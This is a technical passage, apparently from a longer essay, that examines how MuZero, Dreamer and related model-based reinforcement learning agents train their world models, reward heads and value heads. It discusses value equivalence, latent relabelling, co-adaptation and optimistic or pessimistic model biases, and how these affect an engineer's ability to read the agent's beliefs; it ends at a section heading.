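MuZero's reward head has its own target, the observed reward. With a squared-error loss, predicting 4.5 for a door that gives no reward adds $4.5^2 = 20.25$ to the loss each time the door appears in the training data. This rules out the model with an even chance and a reward of 4.5, even though its value for the door is correct.

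Training rules that model out only where there are data. If the agent has never opened this door or anything like it, no term in the loss penalises the false reward. In other cases the data exist but contain little information. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat the result of a board game as a reward on the final move, with no rewards before it. An accurate reward head therefore predicts zero for almost every position in a game of Go, and most of what MuZero learns about how positions differ must come from its value and policy targets.

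A model with the correct reward can still have the wrong transitions. Suppose there is also a kitchen worth 5. A door that always leads to the kitchen and a door with an even chance of the treasure room or the empty room are both worth 4.5, with no immediate reward in either case, so a model can confuse them and still predict the right value. Some training losses favour the wrong model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* analyses a loss that samples a next state from the model and compares its value with that of the actual next state. If the door truly gives an even chance, the correct model's sample matches the actual state half the time and is off by 10 the other half, for an average squared error of 50. A model that always predicts the kitchen is off by 5 every time, for an average of 25. Training on this loss would therefore favour the model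 that wrongly treats the outcome as certain. The paper's correction subtracts the variance of the model's own predicted values, which makes the two models score equally.

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it can't assign two outcomes an even chance. The same paper proves that a deterministic model can still match one-step values when outcomes are random. In the lamp example, the button works 70% of the time and the agent always waits after pressing it. The model can predict a reward of 0.7 and a latent state worth 7, which gives $0.7 + 0.9\times 7 = 7$, the correct value. This latent state corresponds to neither a lit lamp nor a dark one. An engineer who decoded it might see a dim lamp and conclude that the model had a false belief, when it had only averaged two real possibilities.

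### Errors that never affect a decision

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues later studied a looser relation, proper value equivalence, which requires only that a model give each policy its correct value function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as the version closest to MuZero's training objective. With ordinary value equivalence, adding more policies and value functions eventually leaves only the true model. But *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves that many models can satisfy the looser relation even when it covers every possible policy.

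Some of this freedom comes from details that don't affect value. If a light in the corner of a room changes colour at random and no policy responds to it, a model can predict any sequence of colours. The freedom can also extend to the agent's own movements. The researchers sampled a properly value-equivalent model of a grid world with four rooms and followed the optimal policy through it. The predicted route contained many diagonal moves, which the real environment forbids, but the errors balanced out so that every policy still had its correct value.

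An engineer who watched that rollout would reasonably say that the agent believed it could move diagonally. Grimm and colleagues also prove that the best policy in such a model is the best policy in the real environment, so although the model contains this false belief, the belief can't explain a failure at this task. It could cause a failure if the reward changed, because the model's errors might no longer cancel out.

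This guarantee requires agreement on every deterministic policy. If the only optimal policy is left out, the planner may overlook it. Under simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's loss also lowers an upper bound on the model's error for a single policy, MuZero's current one. Low error for one policy may not be enough for planning. If the lamp agent's policy is always to wait, a model in which the button never works gives every state its correct value, but a planner that relied on this model would never discover that pressing was worthwhile.

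The researchers tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies and training MuZero's model on those policies' value functions too. The extra loss slightly improved the median score across 57 Atari games, which suggests that agreement on more policies helps in practice as well as in theory.

### How accurate MuZero's model is in practice

A trained MuZero might generalise beyond its current policy, or fail to reach value equivalence even for that policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* tests both possibilities. Its authors trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards the model predicted with those the environment paid:

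$$\text{error} = \Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

The value head plays no part in this measure, so it can't hide the model's mistakes.

On the agent's own policy, predictions a few steps ahead had almost no error, but the error grew steadily up to the full length of the training unrolls, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model therefore wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy and horizon it had trained on. This fits the decoded rollouts, which also became less accurate with length.

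The researchers then tested every eight-action sequence in Cart Pole and every four-action sequence in the other games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. Errors were larger for less likely sequences in all three environments. This pattern seemed to strengthen during training, perhaps because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

A sensible planner would avoid most of those unlikely sequences, so a more relevant test is whether a model can identify a better policy than the current one. The researchers saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout,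 possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

These errors limited planning. The researchers ran tree search with the learned model but gave every action equal prior probability instead of using the policy head's probabilities. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value head's estimates with random rollouts through the model. This search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

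Restoring the policy head's probabilities helped, and the search then played better than the policy head alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. A check on Cart Pole supported the researchers' explanation that the policy head keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Removing the value head makes this a harsher test than ordinary play, so the failures don't mean that MuZero's normal search is useless.

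An agent's world model depends on what the agent has been pursuing. Suppose a CoinRun agent has spent most of its training running right. Its model will be most reliable about running right and least reliable about stopping to climb onto a ledge. If the model predicts no reward on the ledge, the agent may have learned something false about coins, or the prediction may be arbitrary because the agent has hardly tried climbing there. An engineer would need to look at the training data to tell which.

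The study doesn't establish that MuZero's objective causes its model to do worse on unfamiliar data. Learned models generally do, and the study includes no comparison with models trained in other ways. It suggests that losses based on reconstruction or latent consistency might generalise better when data are scarce, but leaves this to future work.

### Relabelling the latent state

Suppose that MuZero had reached a perfect score on all its targets. Its latent states could still use any of countless different codes. Let $\phi$ be any invertible function that turns one latent state into another. Starting from MuZero's three functions $h$, $g$ and $f$, and writing $g_r$ and $g_s$ for the reward and the next latent state that $g$ outputs, we can build a new agent:

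$$h' = \phi\circ h \qquad g'_r(s,a) = g_r(\phi^{-1}(s),a) \qquad g'_s(s,a) = \phi\big(g_s(\phi^{-1}(s),a)\big) \qquad f' = f\circ\phi^{-1}$$

The new encoder translates the starting state into the new code. The new dynamics function translates the state back into the old code, makes the same prediction as the old function, and translates the result into the new code. The new prediction function also translates the state back before it computes a value and action probabilities. Every reward, value and action probability is the same as before, so the prediction losses are identical. The penalty on large weights may favour one code over another, but not because of what the code means.

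In the column of squares, for example, one agent numbers the squares from 1 at the top to 5 at the bottom, so moving down adds 1. Another numbers them from the bottom, so moving down subtracts 1. The reward is at the bottom, so the square just above it is number 4 for the first agent and number 2 for the second, and each agent's value head correctly gives it a value of 1. But if we move the value head from the first agent to the second, it gives that square 0.81, the correct value for the highest of the three middle squares. The head still has the same goal, but its input now uses a different numbering.

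Relabelling is therefore a serious problem for anyone who studies a value head in isolation, but a manageable one for an engineer with the whole agent, who can encode screens whose contents are known and train a probe on the results. If the new code is a rotation or a rescaling of the old one, a linear probe will work equally well on both. A more complicated code can keep all the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Distances also depend on the code. A relabelling that multiplies every latent state by 10 makes squared prediction errors 100 times larger without changing the agent's behaviour.

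MuZero's loss also allows the dynamics function's predicted latent states to encode information differently from the encoder's, as long as the heads work on both. A probe trained on encoded states could then fail on an accurate rollout. *What model does MuZero learn?* cites an earlier finding that MuZero's dynamics can diverge considerably from real transitions. A gap between predicted and encoded latent states could therefore come from false predictions or from a difference in encoding, and you can't tell which by measuring the gap.

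### What other training objectives pin down

Other objectives remove some of this freedom. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) arranges them on a spectrum from reconstructing observations to predicting only what affects value. The facts that the latent state must contain change along this spectrum, and neither end guarantees everything an engineer might need. A latent state sufficient for predicting future images may still omit something that affects reward. For example, if two coins look identical but only one gives a reward, a model can predict every image perfectly without distinguishing them.

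TD-MPC2 uses a latent consistency loss like the one Guei and colleagues added to MuZero for their Atari experiments. The loss encourages predicted and encoded states to use the same representation, so a probe trained on encoded states is more likely to work on rollouts. But it doesn't determine what information the encoder keeps, because an encoder can also make its latent states easier to predict by discarding information.

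Training on reconstruction doesn't fix the code the latent state uses, since a decoder can undo any relabelling of the states before drawing the image, but the decoder does let an engineer translate that code into images. Reconstruction also does little to make the latent state keep small objects, like the ball that was missing from the decoded images of Breakout. A coin that occupies 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image accounts for only about 0.1% of the pixels, however important it is to the task.

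Several recent versions of Dreamer drop reconstruction for this reason. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compare the latent state with an embedding, a vector that the encoder computes from the current image. Their loss is

$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch of examples, between feature $i$ of the projected latent state and feature $j$ of the embedding. The left-hand sum is small when matching features rise and fall together. The right-hand sum is small when different features carry different information. A constant latent state would correlate with nothing and score badly, so the loss discourages the agent from discarding everything.

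Morihira and colleagues tested this on five control tasks in which they shrank the important objects. For example, they shrank a ball to a twelfth of its size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. R2-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3. On one of the tasks, hiding parts of the image showed that R2-Dreamer's policy depended mainly on the area around the target, while the other agents' depended on more diffuse areas. This suggests that reconstruction can leave out small objects that matter, although a low score alone doesn't prove that the information is missing from the latent state.

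Matching the current image doesn't require the latent state to predict anything. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained their agent, NE-Dreamer, to predict the embedding of the next image from its history. On four navigation tasks that require memory, it outperformed both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer with networks of the same size. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the researchers used the current image's embedding as the target. They also trained decoders on the frozen latent states of all three agents. In the examples they show, important objects persisted in the images decoded from NE-Dreamer's states but faded soon after appearing in the other agents' images.

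*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024), which is closer to MuZero, replaces reconstruction with predictions of value and of the action the agent has just taken. Predicting past actions encourages the latent state to keep whatever the agent's actions change, which helps when rewards are rare. It does little to preserve a stationary object that the agent hasn't touched. MuDreamer performed better than DreamerV3 when unrelated videos replaced the background. The researchers also attached a decoder for viewing rollouts and blocked it from influencing the rest of the agent, so the images show what the agent had kept without being trained to reconstruct images.

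The choice of training objective can greatly affect performance. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) compares several objectives on Crafter, using a score that gives extra weight to rare achievements. The paper's own agent, also called Dreamer-CDP, predicts the embedding of the next image.

| Main training signal, besides reward and Dreamer's internal losses | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the next image (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
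| Image reconstruction (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Value and past actions (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| None | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two scores could be due to chance, but both are far ahead of the others. Reward prediction and Dreamer's internal losses evidently gave the agent too little to learn from in Crafter. Hauri and Zenke suggest that MuDreamer did poorly because actions in the game provide a weak training signal. These scores measure how well the agents play, so they are only indirect evidence of what the latent states contain.

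The objectives differ in what they require of a latent state and what they allow it to omit:

| Training signal | What it encourages the latent state to keep | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, value and policy | Differences that affect return or the agent's choices | Anything else in the scene |
| Latent consistency | Whatever makes the next encoded state predictable | Anything the encoder discards |
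| Image reconstruction | Features that cover many pixels | Small objects, even important ones |
| Embedding of the current image | Features in the encoder's embedding | What happens next |
| Embedding of the next image | Predictable features of the next embedding | Anything the encoder discards |
| Past actions | Changes that the agent causes | Objects the agent doesn't affect |

Kim argues that a latent state should keep what its purpose requires and discard what interferes, rather than keep as much as possible. That is sensible advice for building an agent to do one task, but an engineer who has to diagnose the agent later may need details that the agent could do without.

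In CoinRun, even a reconstruction objective may not make the model encode the coin separately from the wall. If every training level has a coin beside the end wall, a latent state that encodes only the wall can satisfy any of these objectives. Changing the objective cannot make up for the lack of training levels where the coin is somewhere else.

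## How the world model and the value head adapt to each other

Many combinations of world model, reward head and value head can satisfy the same training objective. Which one an agent learns depends partly on how the parts affect one another during training. Parts that train together tend to co-adapt, so that one absorbs another's errors or conventions. An engineer who reads one part alone may then attribute to it something that came from another part.

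### Reward errors and the shared latent state

After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It calculates these effects, called the gradient, backwards from a head's output through the latent state to the encoder. An error in predicted reward can therefore change how the agent encodes its observations.

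Suppose the latent state is a single number, $z = wx$, where $w$ is the encoder's weight and $x$ is 1 if a coin is on the screen and 0 if not. The reward head predicts $uz$, where $u$ is the head's weight, and the true reward for a coin is 1. When a coin is on the screen, the loss is $(uw-1)^2$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $2u(uw-1)$. If $w$ starts at 0.1 and we take one gradient descent step of size 0.1, $w$ rises to 0.28 when $u$ is 1 and falls to −0.12 when $u$ is −1. The two encoders represent a coin with opposite signs only because their heads started with different weights. If $u$ is 0, the slope is 0, so this loss doesn't change $w$ until $u$ changes.

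A probe can still work after a change of sign. The larger concern is that reward and value errors help determine which facts the latent state contains. In MuZero, the only other influence is the policy loss. In DreamerV2, the second generation of Dreamer, gradients from the reward head and the image decoder reach the world model, but gradients from the policy head and the value head do not.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each signal matters by blocking it and retraining the agent on 55 Atari games. Scores within 5% of each other counted as a tie. The unmodified agent had a median score of 1.64, on a scale where a professional human player scores 1.

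| Blocked signal | Games helped | Games hurt | Ties | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradients | 15 | 22 | 18 | 1.68 |
| Image gradients | 3 | 51 | 1 | 0.04 |

If blocking reward gradients made no difference on average, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 22 would occur by chance about a third of the time. Hafner and his colleagues suggest that a latent state not tailored to past rewards may generalise better, which would explain the games that improved. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 14 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an early paper on DreamerV3. They blocked either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

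This is good news for anyone who wants to read Dreamer's world model separately, but it is indirect, since both experiments measured only scores.

Hansen and Wang came closer to measuring the world model itself. They pretrained their reproduction of Dreamer 4 without rewards, then trained two versions of its dynamics model for another 30,000 steps each. One version also trained a reward head and let its gradients flow back into the dynamics model, while the other trained without rewards. The results are averages over 200 tasks.

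| Measure | Better if | Without reward gradients | With reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction (decibels) | Higher | 35.67 | 35.68 |
| Error with shuffled actions, relative to correct ones | Higher | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| Rollout gain over repeating the last frame (decibels) | Higher | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Re-encoding error | Lower | 1.306 | 1.318 |
| Instability while removing noise | Lower | 0.304 | 0.286 |
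| Disagreement between predictions | Lower | 0.515 | 0.510 |

Reward gradients could not affect the reconstruction scores, because the encoder and decoder were frozen. On the other five measures, the version with reward gradients did slightly better than the version without on three and slightly worse on two. Hansen and Wang saw no significant difference.

The frozen encoder also limits the comparison, because reward gradients could not change how the agent encodes an image, which is the effect that matters most in MuZero. Training also introduced these gradients only after 180,000 steps without them. All six measures concern prediction quality, so they don't show whether the dynamics model's internal states came to represent reward differently.

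### The policy chooses the data

Blocking gradients doesn't completely separate the world model from the value head, because the world model learns from experience that the policy collected. In Hansen and Wang's work, this influence looks larger than that of reward gradients. When they trained the dynamics model for 30,000 extra steps on data spread evenly across tasks, its rollouts improved by 0.68 decibels and its shuffled-action ratio by 0.27. The differences for reward gradients were 0.13 decibels and −0.05. The comparison is rough because the gains from even sampling are relative to the model before the extra steps, so longer training may account for some of them.

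They also fine-tuned the model on 50 episodes per task from different sources and tested it on ten tasks that were absent from pretraining. These are the rollout gains, in decibels, for two of the sources:

| Source of fine-tuning data | Tested on expert episodes | Tested on human play |
|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 2.64 | 3.04 |
| Human play | 2.20 | 5.58 |

Each model did better than the other on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. Similarly, MuZero's model was most accurate about the policy from its own training stage.

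An agent that collects its own data can get permanently stuck with a false belief. Suppose it has two buttons. The left one lights a lamp 50% of the time and the right one 70%, but the agent's first two presses of the right button both fail, which happens 9% of the time. A world model that simply fits the data then predicts that the right button never works. The agent switches to the left button, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

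Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, trace it to work from the 1970s and argue that it applies to agents such as Dreamer. In a fully observable environment, the model $p_\infty$ and policy $\pi_\infty$ that training settles on need only satisfy

$$p_\infty(s'|s,\pi_\infty(s)) = p^*(s'|s,\pi_\infty(s))$$

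where $p^*$ is the true environment. The model has to be right about the actions the policy takes, and can be wrong about all the others. Its predicted return for the current policy is also correct, so comparing the value head with a rollout would reveal nothing amiss.

An agent's lasting errors tend to be pessimistic ones about actions it seldom takes, because it keeps trying actions it overrates, and so can correct the error, but avoids those it underrates. If the first two presses had succeeded, for example, the agent would have overrated the right button, kept pressing it and learned its real value. Which actions an agent seldom takes depends on its reward, as with the CoinRun agent that hardly ever tried the ledge.

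### Value heads that copy or conceal errors

Dreamer's value head learns mostly from the world model's rollouts, so it inherits the world model's mistakes. Suppose a door leads to a prize worth 10 half the time, but the world model predicts a 90% chance. Ignoring delay, the value head learns to output 9, which is consistent with the world model's prediction, but the correct value is 5.

DreamerV3's additional loss on recorded experience is a partial safeguard, with 0.3 times the weight of the loss on rollouts. If rollouts gave a target of 9 and recorded experience gave a target of 5, the value head would settle at about $(9 + 0.3\times 5)/1.3 \approx 8.1$. The actual correction would be smaller, because the targets for recorded experience combine real rewards with returns from rollouts.

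MuZero's training has the opposite effect. Its value targets come from real play, but the loss compares them with the value head's output at latent states that the dynamics function predicted. Suppose that in place of the treasure room, the dynamics function always predicts a slightly distorted empty room. The value head can learn to assign 10 to the distorted state and 0 to a real empty room. The model's error then does no harm, and an engineer who decodes the rollout sees an error that the value head already corrects for. Such compensation would explain why TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite inaccurate rollouts.

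When the world model and the value head agree in Dreamer, the value head may simply have copied the model, whereas in MuZero it may have learned to compensate for the model's errors.

### Policies and searches that feed on errors

A planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is often the one the model overrates most. Suppose 100 untried actions are each worth 5, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. If the errors were half as large, it would still be about 6.25. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that better average accuracy doesn't prevent serious failures at the points an optimiser chooses.

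*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard method produced very large action values when a simulated robot learned to open a drawer. The method fitted its model to data and trained the policy inside that model. The researchers suspect that the policy was exploiting the model's inaccuracies.

MuZero's tree search creates another feedback loop, because it supplies some of the heads' training targets. Suppose that in an Atari game, a false prediction makes the search's value estimate 4 too high. If that estimate enters the value target after five real steps with a discount of 0.9, the target is too high by $0.9^5 \times 4 \approx 2.4$. The value head learns this inflated value, which later searches then use. In board games, MuZero avoids this problem by using the game's final result as the value target.

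The policy head has a similar problem in both kinds of game. If a false prediction makes a good move look bad, the search visits that move less, the policy head gives it a lower probability, and the next search visits it even less. The agent also plays the move less, so it seldom gets the real results that would correct the prediction. Overrating a move is easier to correct, since the agent will play the move and see the actual result.

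### Models trained to satisfy the value head

So far, co-adaptation has been a side effect of training. Some methods connect the parts on purpose. A value-aware loss judges the world model by the value of the states it predicts:

$$L = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim \hat p}\big[V(\hat s')\big] - V(s')\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state and $s'$ is the actual next state. The loss penalizes the world model's mistakes only when they change the value head's output. If the value head wrongly gives a kitchen and a pit of lava the same value, the world model incurs no loss for predicting the kitchen when the agent is about to fall into the lava. The value head's error has then caused an error in the world model, which will remain after the value head is corrected until the world model trains again.

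Estimating the average from a single sample adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the expected loss, so this kind of loss favoured the overconfident model that always predicted the kitchen. That confidence was a by-product of the loss, and an engineer would be wrong to read it as the agent's belief.

MuZero trains the world model and the value head with the same loss. Subtracting the variance corrects this loss for the world model but not for the value head, because the corrected loss constrains only the average value. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* therefore recommends the corrected loss for the model and a conventional value loss for the value head. In 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value errors except where outcomes were almost certain. It also clearly improved a MuZero-style agent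 on simulated humanoid tasks, but made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

Latent consistency losses can also force the world model and the value head to adapt to each other. Suppose a button lights a lamp 70% of the time, and the agent encodes a dark lamp, worth 0, as 0 and a lit lamp, worth 10, as 1. A deterministic model that minimises squared error in the latent state will predict 0.7 after a press, and the value-aware loss requires that state to have a value of 7. A value head that rises in a straight line from 0 to 10 satisfies both losses, but one that jumps from 0 to 10 halfway doesn't. In the second case, the value head, the model or the encoding has to change, even though the agent has observed nothing new about lamps.

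### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Other methods make the world model's forecasts depend on what would be good or bad for the agent. In simplified form, they choose a model $\hat p$ to maximise one of these quantities:

$$\text{optimistic: } \mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat p(s'|s,a)\big] + \alpha J(\hat p,\pi) \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat p(s'|s,a)\big] - \lambda J(\hat p,\pi)$$

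The expectation measures how well the model fits the data, and $J$ is the return the model predicts for the policy. The weights $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set how strong the bias is.

Optimism is a remedy for the two-button problem, because an agent whose model leans towards good outcomes will try the right button again. Mete and colleagues added an optimistic loss to DreamerV3. When a rollout goes better than the value head predicted, the loss raises the probability the model assigns to the transitions in that rollout. This is the policy head's training rule, applied to predicted states instead of actions. The loss raised the average score on 26 Atari games from 97% to 153% of human level, although *Krull* and *Up N Down* account for nearly all of that gain and scores fell on 11 games.

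The bias has to be mild. Mete and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0001, and performance on a sparse-reward balancing task was poor when they raised it to 0.1. With such a small weight, the data should dominate where the agent has plenty, and optimism should matter most for things it has rarely tried. An engineer investigating behaviour in a new setting is likely to be interested in the model's forecasts about those rarely tried things. The theory behind the method guarantees convergence to the truth only if $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, but Mete and colleagues kept it constant.

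Eysenbach and colleagues went further and trained the model and the policy on a single objective. If chance affects the outcome, the best model under that objective is deliberately inaccurate. It multiplies the true probability of each trajectory by its return, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}$$

Suppose a door leads with equal probability to a room with a return of 9 or a room with a return of 1. The model will predict the better room with a probability of $4.5/(4.5+0.5) = 0.9$. An engineer who read 0.9 as the agent's estimate of the actual probability would conclude that the agent had badly misjudged where the door leads, even though the training worked as intended on accurate information.

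The trained models made similar forecasts. In a grid world, random noise pushed the agent in every direction equally, but the model predicted that the noise would push it towards the goal. In a task where a robot arm had to push a puck, the model predicted that the puck would move towards the arm before the arm touched it. A running robot's model overestimated its chance of staying upright after tripping. Taken literally, these predictions about physics are false, but they resulted from the training objective and may have made the tasks easier to learn.

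Pessimistic models suit agents that must learn from fixed records and can't check their predictions by acting. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) introduced RAMBO, a method that trains the policy to increase the predicted return and the model to reduce it while still fitting the records. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains the policy and model against each other, and notes that this changes the model in the opposite direction from models that adapt while an agent gathers new data.

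If a pessimistic CoinRun agent is trained on recordings in which players only ran right, its model might predict that climbing onto the ledge ends in a fall, even though no recording shows one. The forecast means roughly that climbing is untested and that a fall would be bad. If a second agent is trained on the same recordings but rewarded for falling, its model would tend to predict a safe climb. The two agents make opposite forecasts from the same evidence because each model predicts whatever its own value head rates poorly.

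It is less clear how far this happens at RAMBO's published settings. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that the original work set $\lambda$ to 0.0003. On recordings of a simulated running robot, they found no clear difference in estimated values between settings of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005, but at 0.05 and 0.1 the values collapsed to very negative numbers. But Rigter and colleagues report that adversarial training was crucial to their results, so a bias too small to appear in the average values might still affect behaviour.

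Qiao and colleagues replace this contest with a value-aware loss that is easier to control. They find the lowest value among states close to the real next state, and train the model to predict a state with that value. If the real state has a value of 8 and the lowest value nearby is 6, the target is 6. Any predicted state with a value of 6 meets this target, even one far from both states. They acknowledge that predicted states could therefore drift far from the real ones, and add a second training scheme that fits the model to recorded transitions, giving more weight to those that help it meet the value target.

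### Reading the parts as a pair

A defender of inspection can reply that co-adapted parts still make sense together, so if the value head cancels the world model's errors, we should read the two jointly. Yu and colleagues give this reply some support by arguing that a model's accuracy is well defined only relative to a set of policies and value functions.

The optimistic door example supports the reply. Eysenbach and colleagues pair their model with a modified reward that, in effect, multiplies each return by the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. The good room then counts as $9 \times 0.5/0.9 = 5$ and the poor one as $1 \times 0.5/0.1 = 5$, so the model and modified reward together give the door its true average of 5. More generally, they prove that the modified objective never overstates the true return, however inaccurate the model is. An engineer who knows the training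 rule can also undo the model's bias by dividing each predicted probability by its return. Here, $0.9/9$ and $0.1/1$ both equal 0.1, so the two rooms are equally likely.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. If the classifier is imperfect, the guarantee can fail. For the robot tasks, the researchers also trained the policy on the ordinary reward, because the modified one discouraged exploration. The policy therefore used the optimistic model without the correction that makes the pair trustworthy.

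A joint reading also loses the distinction the engineer wanted. In another of Eysenbach's grid worlds, the model was too coarse to represent obstacles and predicted that the agent could sometimes move through them. The modified reward penalised moves near the obstacles, and the agent reached its goal. Someone who read the parts separately would find a belief that obstacles are sometimes passable and a dislike of moving near them. Together they produce sensible behaviour, but the apparent dislike actually reflects where the model is unreliable. If this agent failed, a joint reading could confirm that it had overrated a route, but not show whether its facts or its goals were to blame.

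The optimistic model's bias has the same form as the ambiguity in Jeffrey's decision theory. It multiplies each probability by $1 + c\,d$, where $d$ is the return minus its average of 5, and $c$ is 0.2. A forecast of 0.9 could come from a probability of 0.5 tilted by this rule or from an unbiased estimate of 0.9, and the engineer can't tell which from the number alone. She can tell from the training recipe if she also knows the values that tilted the model, but those values may have changed since.

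A world model and value head that have adapted to each other are also harder to repair. Suppose the designers swap the two returns, so that the room the model gives probability 0.9 is now worth 1 and the other is worth 9. The door's true average return is still 5. With the new rewards and the old model, the agent predicts $0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times 9 = 1.8$ and may avoid a door it should open. A world model that contained only beliefs would still have worked with the new rewards.

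An agent can behave in a biased way even when its world model is unbiased. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics and introduces pessimism only when it samples from that distribution to train the policy. An engineer could therefore examine the distribution before the method adds pessimism. This isn't possible with MuZero, because its value head and dynamics function adjust to each other throughout training and no explicit rule describes how. Dreamer is an intermediate case. Its dynamics predictor learns to match encoded observations, so its forecasts are reasonable evidence of what the agent believes where it has plenty of experience, but its value head can't serve as an independent check on them.

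## Which parts determine what the agent does

The argument's last premise is that the world model, the reward head and the value head determine what the agent does. If something else determines its actions, an engineer could read all three parts correctly and still misjudge the agent. Whether the premise holds depends on how the agent turns predictions into actions, which PlaNet, MuZero and Dreamer each do differently.

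### From predictions to actions

Suppose we take an agent trained to collect coins, stop all learning, and edit its reward head to predict 10 points for mushrooms and nothing for coins. PlaNet scores its plans by predicted reward alone, so it would go for the next mushroom within its planning horizon. Dreamer would keep collecting coins, because its policy head chooses every action and its reward head is used only in training.

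MuZero falls between the two. Its tree search would count the new reward whenever a simulation reached a mushroom. But the value head that evaluates the end of each simulation and the policy head that steers the search would both still favour coins.

The policy head's influence can be decisive. Suppose a MuZero agent in CoinRun can either run right or climb onto a ledge, and the policy head gives these actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. An untried action starts with a value of 0, so after $N$ simulations that all ran right, the search tries climbing only if

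$$c \times 0.01\,\sqrt{N} \;>\; Q(\text{right}) + c \times 0.99\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N}$$

Even if running right has the lowest possible value, 0, this requires $N$ to be greater than 98. With the 50 simulations per move that MuZero runs in Atari games, the search would never simulate climbing, so it wouldn't matter what the world model predicted about the ledge or what the reward head predicted about the coin on it. In training, MuZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the root of the tree, which makes the search less likely to miss an action in this way.

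### How much search adds

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues measured how much MuZero's search contributes at each stage. They trained versions of the agent on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full agent.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
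|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but not when tested | 90.3% |
| Both of these and when tested | 100% |

An agent that trained with search but acted from its policy head alone kept about nine tenths of its performance. Search during testing helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. In most of the tasks tested, the world model contributed mainly by helping to train the policy head.

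When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the real simulator instead of their learned world model, median scores rose by only about two percentage points, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with the largest search. If false beliefs were the problem, better predictions should have improved the agents' behaviour, but they made little difference for most of these agents.

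Those agents were playing the games they had trained on, where there was little left to correct. Hamrick and colleagues' experiment with Minipacman, a simplified maze game, is a better comparison for an engineer. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, then hurt. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. Even exact predictions of each move's result couldn't make up for value and policy heads that didn't suit the new mazes.

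The value head can also matter more than the search in other kinds of planners. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares several planners on TwoRoom, where an agent has to find the doorway between two rooms. Distance in the latent space was a poor guide to how far the agent still had to travel, because points on opposite sides of a wall can look close. When the planners used a learned value function instead, most succeeded almost every time, even though their search rules and amounts of computation differed greatly.

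An agent's success doesn't show that the model's scores picked the right actions, either. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) points out that the search determines which plans the model scores, and that frequent replanning lets an agent recover from a bad choice. The paper therefore proposes carrying out the plans a planner considered and comparing the results with the scores.

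### The coin, the wall and the way right

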